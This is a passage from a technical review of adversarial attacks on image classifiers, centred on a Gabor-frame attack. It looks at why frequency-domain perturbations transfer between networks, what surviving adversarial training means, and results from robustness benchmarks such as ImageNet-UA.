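These corrections apply only if Kouni and colleagues counted every error, and they would change somewhat with the models' clean accuracy. For example, the ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% clean accuracy. At that accuracy, the corrected figures would be about 11% for AutoAttack and about 53% for the Gabor-frame attack.

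The ranking is the same under either convention. Removing the clean errors widens the gap, because they are a larger share of the baselines' totals. But on robust ImageNet models, "twice as often as AutoAttack" could become five or nine times as often, and AutoAttack's perturbations may hardly transfer there at all.

### Measurements that would settle the question

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of each attack's perturbations after clipping are the most useful missing numbers and the simplest to collect. They would show whether the Gabor perturbations were larger than the baselines' and whether they grew when the budget doubled. The step size, the share of perturbations that ended on the ellipsoid's surface, and the value of $\eta$ would explain why.

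The next step is to plot success against perturbation size. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a range of budgets wide enough for the attack to reach 100% success. Dong and colleagues found that the order of two defences can change with the budget, so a comparison at one or two budgets can mislead. When the attacks use sets of different shapes, the horizontal axis should be a measure that applies to all of them, such as the ℓ2 length of the final perturbation or its SSIM. If the Gabor-frame attack still leads at equal length and at equal SSIM, the objection about size fails. Its curve should begin at budgets far below 4/255, where the ellipsoid must eventually become small enough to matter.

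The experiments also lack an ℓ2 baseline. The Gabor-frame attack is a weighted ℓ2 attack, so comparing it with ordinary ℓ2 PGD at the same average perturbation length would isolate the effect of the weights. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that some of its lead over AutoAttack comes from the change of norm.

Drawing random perturbations from the surface of the ellipsoid, clipping them and counting the errors would show how much the optimisation matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests the same test with noise of the correct norm, to check that a white-box attack does better than chance. Here the test would mainly show whether the ellipsoid is too large. If random perturbations fool the models nearly as often as the attack does, it is too large, and calling the attack's perturbations "adversarial" means little.

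Doubling the number of steps is another standard check. If the attack succeeds more often with 40 steps but not with twice the perturbation budget, the number of steps was limiting its success.

Testing the claim about Gabor frames requires a separate experiment that keeps the half-lengths of the ellipsoid but randomly reassigns them to different frequencies. The new set has the same volume, elongation and average gain on random gradients, but is no longer connected to the frame. If the success rates at equal perturbation length do not change, elongation explains them. If they fall, these models are more sensitive to the frequencies that the Gabor construction favours.

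## Why transform-domain perturbations transfer between models

Until someone runs that experiment, Gabor-frame perturbations could transfer between models for at least four reasons. Kouni and colleagues give three, mostly without distinguishing them: different architectures are sensitive to some of the same frequencies, the attack avoids overfitting to pixel-level features of its source model, and Gabor frames match the patterns in natural images. The fourth is that the perturbations are simply larger. Each explanation predicts a different experimental result.

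| Explanation | Test | Result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Networks share frequency sensitivities | Compare bands with equally many coefficients, at equal perturbation size | One band transfers best for most pairs of models |
| A smaller search space prevents overfitting to the source | Attack the same number of randomly chosen coefficients | Random coefficients transfer better than no restriction |
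| Perturbations resemble natural-image features | Scramble the transform's patterns, keep their frequencies, and rerun the attack | Transfer falls |
| Perturbations are larger | Compare attacks at equal final length | The lead disappears |

A first-order estimate helps to separate these. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the loss gradients of the source and the target at the same image. An ℓ2 attack on the source moves the image by $\varepsilon g_s/\|g_s\|_2$, which raises the target's loss by about

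$$\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\,\cos(g_s, g_t).$$

If a filter $P$ restricts the attack to some of the coefficients, the gain becomes

$$\varepsilon\,\|Pg_t\|_2\,\cos(Pg_s, Pg_t).$$

The restriction discards part of the target's gradient, so it helps only if the source and target gradients are better aligned in the part that remains. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and half their squared length at low frequencies, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 at low frequencies and 0.1 at high frequencies. The gain on the target is then $0.35\varepsilon$ for the unrestricted attack and $0.42\varepsilon$ for the low-frequency attack, even though the restriction reduces the gain on the source from $\varepsilon$ to $0.71\varepsilon$.

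Keeping a random subset of coefficients shortens the gradient but leaves the cosine about the same. Keeping 18% of them would cut the gain to about 43% of its full value. So a smaller search space doesn't help by itself, at least to first order. Any benefit has to come from later steps, when an unrestricted attack might climb peaks in the source's loss that the target lacks. A larger perturbation helps in every direction where the cosine is positive.

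### Four masks of equal size

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested the first two explanations against each other. Several low-frequency attacks had recently done well, including the winner of a 2018 competition, which smoothed its gradients with a Gaussian filter, but it was unclear whether they worked because they used low frequencies or because they searched fewer dimensions.

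The experiment used four masks on the DCT coefficients of 299 × 299 ImageNet images. One kept an $n \times n$ block of low frequencies, and the other three each kept the same number of middle, high or randomly selected frequencies. Sharma and colleagues averaged the results for the random mask over three draws. They tried $n$ = 32, 64, 128 and 256. At $n = 128$, each mask keeps 18.3% of the coefficients.

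The attack was the momentum iterative method, which is similar to ℓ∞ PGD but accumulates gradients over its steps. The mask filters the perturbation instead of the whole image, and filters it again at the end. The attack therefore follows the loss on the image it submits, unlike the masked-input attacks described earlier.

Sharma and colleagues attacked 1,000 images in one step or ten, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They also tried to force a chosen wrong class, using ten steps and a limit of 32/255. The undefended target was NASNet-Large. The five defended targets were an Inception-ResNet v2 trained with ensemble adversarial training, and the same network with each of four preprocessing steps from the top defences in a 2017 competition: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, geometric transformations, and median smoothing. Four source models and five defended targets gave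 20 transfer pairs.

The low-frequency mask beat the other three throughout, so the number of coefficients can't explain its success. It also beat an attack with no mask on some targets, but not on others.

| Setting | Low frequencies compared with no mask |
|---|---|
| White-box, undefended network | Worse |
| White-box, adversarially trained network | Better with one step or a chosen class, about equal with ten steps |
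| Made on the adversarially trained network, used on it behind a preprocessing defence | Much better |
| Transfer to defended networks, any wrong class | Much better |
| Transfer to defended networks, chosen class | Both fail |
| Transfer between undefended networks | No better |

Defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. The denoiser, which had won the competition, added no protection against these perturbations to the adversarially trained network behind it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences share a weakness at low frequencies, and that restricting perturbations to those frequencies does not improve attacks on undefended networks because those networks share weaknesses at other frequencies too.

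The low-frequency perturbations were probably not much larger than the others in Euclidean length. A one-step attack sets every value to plus or minus $\varepsilon$ and then filters the result. If the filtered gradient's values are roughly normally distributed, the filter keeps at least $2/\pi$ of the squared length, whichever mask it uses, so the final perturbations have between 80% and 100% of their unfiltered length. At 16/255, however, the low-frequency perturbations with $n \le 128$ were noticeable, though people could still recognise the pictures.

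### The dispute over high and low frequencies

If networks share frequency sensitivities, it should be possible to say which frequencies those are. Researchers have given conflicting answers.

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues measured how strongly a network's highest class score responds to each DCT component of the perturbation. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks responded most at high frequencies, and ordinary ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks at low to middle ones. The pattern persisted with a different architecture (VGG-16), with ℓ2 attacks, and when the images in the larger datasets were shrunk. They therefore attribute it to the datasets rather than to image size or architecture.

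They also trained 36 networks per dataset on images with some frequencies missing. Dropping 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Dropping most of the highest quarter hardly affected accuracy except on CIFAR-10.

These measurements were made on single networks and don't test transfer, but they suggest where a shared sensitivity might come from. Networks trained on the same images would learn to use the same frequencies. Every pair of networks in the experiments of Kouni and colleagues shares a dataset, so we can't tell from their results whether the common weakness comes from the architectures or the data. Attacking networks trained on different images of the same classes would help to separate these two explanations.

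Dataset dependence also poses a difficulty for a fixed Gabor set. By the earlier calculation from the published settings, the ellipsoid is longest for waves that repeat every four pixels on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. If the two datasets lead networks to use different frequencies, it would be surprising for the same wave period to suit both. Perhaps networks trained on either dataset are sensitive enough around that frequency, or perhaps the perturbations are large enough that matching the frequency matters little.

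Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) propose a more complicated answer in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*. They used wavelet packets, which split the detail coefficients again at each level as well as the blurred copy. Three levels give eight bands, each labelled with three letters, *a* for a low-pass filter and *d* for a high-pass one. They compared the clean coefficients in each band with those attacked by FGSM and PGD, across three datasets and four architectures, and found the lowest cosine similarity in the band *daa*. They interpret this band as the high-frequency part of a low-frequency band, although their conclusion describes it the other way round.

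The labels probably account for the puzzle. Common wavelet software writes the first split first, so *daa* would be a high-pass filter followed by two low-pass ones. Each split also discards every second coefficient, which reverses the order of frequencies in the high-pass half. For example, the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes the constant pattern (1, 1). On this reading *daa* is the highest-frequency band of all, and the published averages fall into a simple order:

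| Band, from lowest to highest frequency | aaa | aad | add | ada | dda | ddd | dad | daa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

A steady decline over all eight bands would be very unlikely if the labels meant something else, but it doesn't show that the perturbations are mostly high-frequency. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so noise spread evenly over the spectrum would produce a similar decline.

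The attack that Zhang, Zeng and colleagues built from this analysis, however, shows that the bands where a perturbation stands out most from the image are not necessarily the ones where an attack works best. Against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, changing only the lowest band succeeded on 95.5% of images, while changing only one of the two bands with the lowest similarity succeeded on 63.7% and 82.2%. Changing all three raised success to 99.5%, but increased the average ℓ2 length from 1.79 to 2.35. Because this attack queries its target, the experiment provides evidence about sensitivity but only indirect evidence about transfer.

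More recent papers still disagree about which frequencies matter. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) finds that CLIP, a network that matches images with text, is most sensitive to middle and high frequencies and that attacks on it shift toward those frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes perturbations that transfer well and are concentrated near the lowest frequencies. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) argues that work on transfer has paid too much attention to low frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* reports that band-limited attacks succeeded at both ends of the spectrum and rejects any explanation based on a single band.

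Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different measurements. An unrestricted attack may put its perturbation budget into high frequencies because the source model's gradient is strongest there, while low frequencies transfer better because the gradients of different networks agree there. The first-order formula allows both. Frequency use may also explain less about robustness than people expect. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) compares 11 networks trained with guidance from brain data and reports that shifts in the frequencies they use do not correspond to their gains in robustness.

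### Frequency-based attacks in a common benchmark

Papers on transfer often compare a new attack with weak baselines. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and tested them under a common protocol. The protocol uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and, in most cases, a ResNet-50 as the source. The targets are eight undefended networks, including the source itself, and five defences, one of which is an adversarially trained network.

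The table shows the main attacks that use frequencies. Success rates are in percent, and the average covers all 13 targets.

| Attack | Use of frequencies | Rank within its category | Average | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-guided sample relevance (FGSRA) | Combines gradients from a neighbourhood in the frequency domain | 3rd of 27 | 68.8 | 46.6 |
| Spectrum simulation (SSM) | Adds noise and rescales DCT coefficients at random | 7th of 19 | 68.7 | 46.0 |
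| Mixed-frequency inputs (MFI) | Adds high frequencies from other images | 10th of 19 | 67.8 | 49.4 |
| Cross-frequency meta-optimization (CMF) | Mixes low-frequency features | 6th of 17 with a convolutional source | 60.7 | 45.3 |
| Frequency-aware perturbation (FAP) | Optimises the most critical frequencies | 7th of 7 | 42.9 | 41.8 |

Plain iterated sign steps average 27.7% and the momentum method 38.3%. Frequency-based attacks are therefore useful, but none leads its category. OPS, the best attack that transforms the input, averages 91.2%. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks across categories, and note that many recent attacks transfer better because they compute gradients on several copies of the image, which takes more computation.

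This extra averaging may matter more than the frequencies. SSM, which varies the image's spectrum, averages 68.7%. An attack that combines differently resized copies of the image averages 68.1%, one that warps the image reaches 74.4%, and one that shuffles and rotates its blocks reaches 74.0%. None of these attacks requires a smaller search space. The results support the idea that successful transfer attacks avoid overfitting to their source model, but these attacks do so by varying the input, whether or not the variation involves frequencies.

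The frequency-based attacks do much less well against the adversarially trained network. They succeed on 41.8% to 49.4% of images, compared with 39.7% for plain iterated steps. More than a dozen attacks of very different strength score between 39% and 41%, so the network probably misclassifies most of those images without any attack. OPS reaches 60.9%. DRA instead fine-tunes the source model so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely, and reaches 70.8%.

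The benchmark also contains a rough repetition of the experiment by Sharma and colleagues. The translation-invariant method (TIM) smooths the gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which is a low-pass filter. Adding it to the momentum method lowers average attack success from 34.3% to 31.1% on the seven undefended targets other than the source, but raises it from 31.5% to 37.7% on the five defences. This matches the 2019 pattern, but the gain comes mostly from defences that clean the image first. Success rises from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model, but only from 40.6% to 41.7% against the adversarially trained network. Low-frequency perturbations may do well against many defences mainly because they survive the cleaning.

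Frequency priors also help attacks transfer to multimodal models. The full method of *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* beat the strongest earlier attack on all six commercial models in its main comparison, by 1.5 to 12.3 percentage points.

### Which explanations fit redundant transforms?

Shared frequency sensitivity has the best experimental support, because Sharma and colleagues compared bands with equal numbers of coefficients and found large differences. That support doesn't automatically extend to the Gabor-frame attack, because the waves that the Gabor ellipsoid favours most, with a period of four pixels in both directions, fall between their low and middle masks. With $n = 128$, the low mask keeps waves with periods of at least about 4.7 pixels along both axes, and the middle mask keeps waves whose shorter period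 is 2.6 to 3.1 pixels.

In practice, the ellipsoid comes close to a band restriction, although it doesn't remove any dimensions. On CIFAR-100, if the gradient were equally strong at all frequencies, most of a step's squared length would lie in about 10% of the dimensions. Sharma and colleagues give little reason to think that this concentration alone helps transfer. The Gabor-frame attack also computes only one gradient per step, at the current image, whereas the successful attacks in the benchmark vary their input. Kouni and colleagues may be right that the Gabor-frame attack overfits less to its source model, but they don't measure this separately.

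The evidence that perturbations transfer because they resemble natural-image features is even weaker. Perlin noise did at least as well as Gabor noise, and with the published settings the Gabor frame affects the attack only through its frequency weights. *Latent Transfer Attack* doesn't isolate the effect of natural structure. It builds perturbations with an image generator's decoder, which gives them that structure, but they are also unusually low in frequency, and the attacks it compares differ in total magnitude.

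Larger size could still explain why the Gabor perturbations transfer, because nobody has published their lengths. Larger perturbations would also explain the attack's high white-box success, whereas a restriction that helped only by preventing overfitting to the source model would tend to weaken the attack on that model.

The most plausible explanation at present combines shared frequency sensitivity and perturbation size, in unknown proportions. None of the evidence shows that redundancy contributes. Fourier PGD, the paper's only frequency-based baseline, differs from the Gabor-frame attack in its transform, norm, weights and probably perturbation size, so its lower success can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

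The rerun proposed earlier, with the same norm and frequency weights in an orthogonal transform such as the Fourier transform or the DCT, still needs a transfer test. The test would need to match the lengths of the final perturbations and report defended and undefended targets separately, since the effect of low frequencies differed so much between them. If the orthogonal attack transfers equally well, the weights are enough without the frame.

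For the published Gabor settings that outcome is almost certain, so a better test of redundancy would use a frame whose set of allowed perturbations no choice of Fourier weights can reproduce. For example, an attacker could build perturbations from orthogonal wavelets and from the undecimated version of the same wavelets, with an ℓ1 limit on the coefficients in both cases. The two transforms use the same patterns, but the undecimated one can place them at every pixel. If its perturbations transferred better at equal length, redundancy would be the likely reason.

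## What it means for an attack to survive adversarial training

Gabor-frame perturbations made on other models fooled adversarially trained networks on 63.4% of ImageNet images and 85.1% of CIFAR-100 images. The rates for ordinary networks were only about 11 points higher. It is tempting to say that the attack survives adversarial training, but that phrase can describe three different findings:

- Inside-set success: the attack fools the model with a perturbation from the set that its training covered.
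- Outside-set success: the perturbation that fools the model lies outside that set.
- Transfer success: the attacker computed the perturbation on a different model.

Only a successful attack inside the perturbation set can show that measurements overestimated the model's robustness. A successful attack outside the set shows that the model's robustness does not extend to some other set. An attack that transfers between two models shows that they share a weakness, and its perturbation may lie inside or outside the set.

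### The three findings in a two-pixel example

Suppose a linear classifier with weights $w = (w_1, w_2)$ gives a two-pixel image a score of 1.2, and its answer is correct as long as the score is positive. Its training covered every perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 1. Such a perturbation can lower the score by at most $|w_1| + |w_2|$.

Suppose $w = (0.7, 0.7)$, and an evaluator tries a weak attack that changes one pixel at a time. The score falls by 0.7 but the answer stays correct, so the evaluator reports that the model is robust on this image. A better attack lowers both pixels by 1 and takes the score to −0.2, an inside-set success that shows the report was wrong.

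Now suppose $w = (1, 0)$. No perturbation in the set lowers the score by more than 1, so the model is robust on this image, as reported. An attacker who limits the rotated coordinates instead of the pixels can lower the first pixel by 1.41 and change the answer, which is an outside-set success.

Suppose a transfer attacker has access only to a source model with weights $(1, 0.2)$. The best perturbation against this model lowers both pixels by 1. It also fools the target $(0.7, 0.7)$, but not the target $(1, 0)$, whose score stays at 0.2. If the attacker raises the budget to 1.5, the same method fools both targets, but the perturbation is now outside the set. A transfer result therefore does not show whether the perturbation is inside the set, which requires a separate measurement.

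Success inside the perturbation set does not always reveal a new weakness either, because the best CIFAR-10 model already fails on a quarter of the test images under perturbations from its own set. A new attack shows that a model's reported robust accuracy was too high only if it breaks images that earlier attacks did not, and an attack with a lower overall success rate can do this. Suppose AutoAttack breaks 53 images out of 100 and a new attack breaks 40, including five that AutoAttack missed. Counting both attacks, the model's robust accuracy falls from 47% to 42%.

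Corrections of this sort still happen, and *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several. One attack compensates when the gradient of one loss term outweighs that of another, and it beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Other researchers found that TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images, can mask gradients at some hyperparameter settings.

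### Where the Gabor-frame results belong

Kouni and colleagues report averages for transfer success, and they also report high white-box success on the defended models. Neither result shows whether the perturbations lie inside the ℓ∞ ball that most of these models were trained on.

Some of the transferred perturbations must lie outside the ball, since they succeed more often than white-box AutoAttack does on the average RobustBench model. If the tested models resemble that average and AutoAttack misses few adversarial examples inside the ball, perturbations outside it account for at least 10 points of the 63.4% success rate and 17 points of the 85.1% rate.

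The true share is probably close to 100%. A perturbation leaves the ℓ∞ ball if even one value changes by more than the budget, and an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, the largest is about 4.6 times the root-mean-square change. Such a perturbation stays within 4/255 only if its root-mean-square change is below about 0.9/255, less than a quarter of what an ℓ∞ attack can use. Perturbations that faint are unlikely to fool robust models more often than AutoAttack, which has full access to the models.

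The published Gabor-frame attacks therefore most likely succeed with perturbations outside the ℓ∞ ball, many of them found by transfer, so they are not evidence that the models' RobustBench scores are wrong. Clipping every Gabor perturbation to the ℓ∞ budget and counting the errors again would settle the question. Any clipped perturbation that still fools the model on an image AutoAttack could not break would lower the model's score.

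Two details of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about adversarial training in particular. First, some of the defended models have an extra component. In the hybrid MixedNUTS, for example, an attack from outside the set may succeed mainly by fooling the non-robust classifier. Second, the perturbations used against defended models came from other defended models, and an attacker who has only ordinary networks might succeed less often.

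### Pixel training against cosine-transform attacks

If the relevant finding is that an attack succeeds outside the set of perturbations used in adversarial training, we also need to know how much protection the training gives there. Awasthi and colleagues measured this for two sets that differ only by a change of basis. They adversarially trained one group of CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ perturbations of the pixels and another against ℓ∞ perturbations of the DCT coefficients, then attacked each group with both kinds of perturbation. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

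| Training | Pixel attack | DCT attack | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ℓ∞ | 44.0 | 27.3 | 80.2 |
| DCT ℓ∞ | 11.8 | 51.9 | 74.9 |

Awasthi and colleagues describe robustness to the attack not used in training as very poor. That is fair for the DCT-trained networks, which lose 40 points of accuracy when the attack moves to pixels and reach only 27% of the pixel-trained networks' accuracy under that attack. The pixel-trained networks lose 17 points when the attack moves to the DCT domain, where they reach about 53% of the DCT-trained networks' accuracy.

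The geometry of the two perturbation sets may explain this asymmetry. If the same limit applies to each pixel and each DCT coefficient, brightening every pixel by that limit changes one DCT coefficient by 32 times the limit. Training on DCT perturbations never includes smooth changes nearly that large. The mismatch is milder in the other direction. If every DCT coefficient changes by 0.06 with random signs, the root-mean-square change to the pixels is also 0.06, and about a third of the pixels change by more than that. Pixel training covers perturbations of the same Euclidean length, though not exactly the same ones.

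This ratio is more informative than raw accuracy because it compares the model with what training could have achieved. When the WideResNet listed by Huang and colleagues is trained on ℓ∞ perturbations and attacked with ℓ2 ones, it keeps 82% of the accuracy of a model trained on ℓ2 perturbations. So protection carries over fairly well between the two usual pixel norms, but less well when the basis changes.

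### ImageNet-UA and its Gabor attack

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark around such ratios. An unforeseen attack is one of a kind that the defender did not use in training. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tests models against six attacks besides the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2:

- ℓ1, which limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes
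- Elastic, which warps the image
- JPEG, which limits the change to each coefficient in the cosine-based encoding of JPEG files
- Fog and Snow, which add simulated weather and let the attacker choose the fog's values or the brightness of each flake
- Gabor, which adds Gabor noise

The Gabor attack, unlike the Gabor noise of Co and colleagues, uses PGD to adjust each kernel's weight, within a limit on the weights' size. It is close to a synthesis attack because the limit applies to the coefficients that build the perturbation. It may be the closest we have to a standard test of adversarially trained models against perturbations built from overlapping patterns.

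An attack's budget $\varepsilon$ has a different meaning for fog than for pixels, so Kang and colleagues set the sizes by experiment. For each attack they trained ResNet-50 networks against it at sizes that doubled each time, from one that training could withstand almost completely to one that ruined the accuracy or made the pictures unrecognisable. They kept six sizes per attack. Let ATA be the best accuracy that adversarial training against attack $a$ achieved at a given size. The score of a model $m$ is

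$$\mathrm{UAR}(a, m) = 100\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(a, \varepsilon_1, m) + \dots + \mathrm{Acc}(a, \varepsilon_6, m)}{\mathrm{ATA}(a, \varepsilon_1) + \dots + \mathrm{ATA}(a, \varepsilon_6)}.$$

A score of 100 means the model does as well as networks trained on the attack itself. For Gabor noise, the six reference accuracies are 84.0%, 79.8%, 79.8%, 66.2%, 44.7% and 14.6%, which sum to 369.1. A model with accuracies of 80%, 70%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 0% would score 100 × 250/369.1, or about 68.

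An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 4.9 against Gabor noise, which means its accuracies at the six perturbation sizes add up to 18 percentage points. Its accuracy is therefore at most 18% even at the smallest size, compared with 94.2% on clean images. Specialised training raises accuracy at that size to 84%. The small Gabor perturbations therefore leave enough information in the image for a network to classify it, so the ordinary network's low accuracy is due to the network itself.

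The spread of sizes matters because a narrow range can mislead. OpenAI's *Transfer of adversarial robustness between perturbation types* (2019), an earlier study of 32 attacks, had already concluded that a wide range of sizes is needed to judge whether robustness carries over. Kang and colleagues give an example in which ℓ∞ training seems to help against ℓ2 attacks over one range of sizes and to hurt over another.

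They then trained 48 models adversarially and averaged each model's scores over the six unforeseen attacks. Up to an ℓ∞ training budget of 4/255, both this average and the ℓ∞ score rose. From 8/255 on, the ℓ∞ score kept rising while the unforeseen average fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Someone testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would have concluded that the models were still becoming more robust.

ℓ2 training did better. It raised the unforeseen average from 14.0 for an undefended model to 50.7. One of the six attacks is ℓ1, which is hardly foreign to a model trained on another ℓp ball, but ℓ1 can't account for most of the gain. An undefended model scores about 20 against it, so a rise to 100 would add only 13 points to an average over six attacks, and the average rose by 37. Kang and colleagues report large improvements against Elastic, Snow and Gabor perturbations. Only the score against fog failed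 to improve much.

Some methods that use no adversarial examples also helped. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image transformations, raised the average of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and its Gabor score from 4.9 to 11.1. Training a larger network on about a billion extra images raised the average from 13.4 to 19.0 and the Gabor score from 5.3 to 8.0. These gains are much smaller than those from ℓ2 training, but neither method reduced clean accuracy.

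The benchmark may overstate the models' robustness to unforeseen attacks. Each attack aims at one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. Kang and colleagues are also not confident that PGD comes close to the worst perturbation for the Gabor, Fog, Snow and Elastic attacks, because those optimisation problems are difficult. The unforeseen sets may therefore contain perturbations that would fool the models but that the attacks did not find.

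### The Gabor column in the later version

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the benchmark in 2023 under the same title. The new version uses the full ImageNet and eight core attacks from a collection of 19, and it replaces the normalised score with plain accuracy at one medium size per attack. UA2 is the average accuracy over the eight core attacks. A study checked that people could still recognise the pictures after attacks of these sizes.

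The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models. The ℓ∞ column uses a budget of 4/255.

| Network and training | ℓ∞ | JPEG | Gabor | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 5 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 58.0 | 39.0 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
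| ViT-base, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Swin-base, ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 15.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 15.3 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 27.7 |

Adversarial training gives the ResNet-50 almost no protection against Gabor noise of this size. ℓ∞ training raises accuracy from 0.9% to 1.2%, and ℓ2 training raises it to 2.5%. CutMix, an ordinary augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another, does as well as ℓ2 training. A Swin-base transformer with no adversarial training has the highest accuracy in the column, although it misclassifies every image under the ℓ∞ attack.

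The JPEG column looks quite different. ℓ2 training takes the ResNet-50 from 0% to 39.7%, and ℓ∞ training with a comparable clean accuracy takes it only to 6.9%. One likely reason is that an ℓ2 ball, unlike an ℓ∞ ball, does not depend on the basis, so training on it also prepares the network for short perturbations of DCT coefficients. (JPEG encoding is not exactly an orthogonal transform of the pixels, since it also converts the colours, so the argument is approximate.)

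The different result for Gabor noise is harder to explain. The attack covers the picture with strong, visible stripes, so its perturbations are probably far larger than the ones in training. Pattern and size both change, as in the Gabor-frame experiments, and their effects can't be separated from the table. Differences in architecture also complicate the comparison. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt and ViT do much better against Gabor noise than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but the table has no ordinarily trained versions of the same networks. A comparison is available for the average over all eight attacks, where an ordinarily trained ConvNeXt of the same size scores 9.7 and the adversarially trained one scores 22.3.

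The two versions of the benchmark seem to disagree about whether ℓ2 training helps against Gabor noise, but a difference in scoring may explain most of this. The 2020 version averages over six perturbation sizes, so a model can score well by withstanding the smaller ones. The later version uses one size, at which a ResNet-50 fails almost completely however it was trained. Adversarial training probably increases the amount of Gabor noise a network can tolerate, but not up to that size.

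The later version also does not reproduce the decline with stronger ℓ∞ training. Its ResNet-50 scores 6.4, 7.9 and 10.0 for training budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. This does not really contradict the result of Kang and colleagues, because the decline they saw began at about 8/255.

### What adversarial training does to frequency sensitivity

Fog was the only attack against which ℓ2 training helped little. Fog varies slowly across an image, so it consists mostly of low frequencies, and there is independent evidence that adversarial training protects least against low-frequency changes. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary networks with networks trained on adversarial perturbations or on images with added Gaussian noise. Both kinds of training made the networks more robust to corruptions concentrated at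 high frequencies, such as noise, and less robust to those concentrated at low frequencies, such as fog and reduced contrast.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how a model can come to rely heavily on a faint high-frequency pattern. One input measures a low-frequency pattern and the other a high-frequency pattern. Their averages are 1 and 0.1 in the first class, and −1 and −0.1 in the second. Photographs vary much more at low frequencies, so suppose the variances within each class are 1 and 0.01. The best linear classifier weights each input by its average divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 10. The high-frequency pattern gets the larger weight because it varies so little within each class.

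Adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 to both inputs during training raises the variances to 2 and 1.01 and changes the weights to 0.5 and about 0.1. The table shows how much one input alone must change to flip the answer on an average image of the class.

| Training | Change in low-frequency input | Change in high-frequency input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| With added noise | 1.02 | 5.2 |

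The classifier has become about 26 times more tolerant of high-frequency changes and about half as tolerant of low-frequency ones. Its decision now depends less on the high-frequency pattern, which noise can easily overwhelm, and more on the low-frequency pattern. Adversarial training has a similar effect because an ℓ2 perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can lower a linear score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The training therefore penalises large weights, and the largest weight in this example is on the high-frequency input.

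Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) report a related effect in deep networks, which are nonlinear, in *Hold Me Tight! Influence of Discriminative Features on Deep Network Boundaries*. They measured how far an image has to move in different directions before the network classifies it differently. Networks were nearly invariant to features that did not help distinguish the classes. Small changes to the training images in some directions could also make a network suddenly invariant to other, orthogonal directions. The researchers identify this as the mechanism by which adversarial training works.

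That mechanism would explain why protection can extend beyond the set of perturbations used in training. If training removes a network's dependence on a feature altogether, changes to that feature become harmless, whatever their size and whatever the shape of the set they come from. But the network still has to rely on its remaining features, and these may be easier to attack than before.

This fits the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. The prediction is less clear for the Gabor-frame attack, because with the published settings its set favours waves that repeat every four pixels, a frequency neither especially low nor especially high. One could test this by adding single waves of equal length and different periods to the test images and recording each defended model's error rate, as Yin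 and colleagues did. If errors peaked near a period of four pixels, the attack would be using a frequency band that adversarial training leaves exposed. If they peaked at much longer periods, frequency would not explain the attack's success on these models, and perturbation size would be a more likely explanation.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tested many more models, though mostly against familiar perturbations. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 1,440 combinations of pretrained network, training loss, fine-tuning method and dataset. Every combination used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 in training. The tests used AutoAttack with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, and 11 common corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression.

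Results varied widely even though the set of perturbations used in training never changed. TRADES did better overall than standard adversarial training, especially in large models. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, ahead of the more popular transformers. So a network's robustness to perturbations outside the training set depends on its architecture and pretraining as well as on the perturbations it was trained against.

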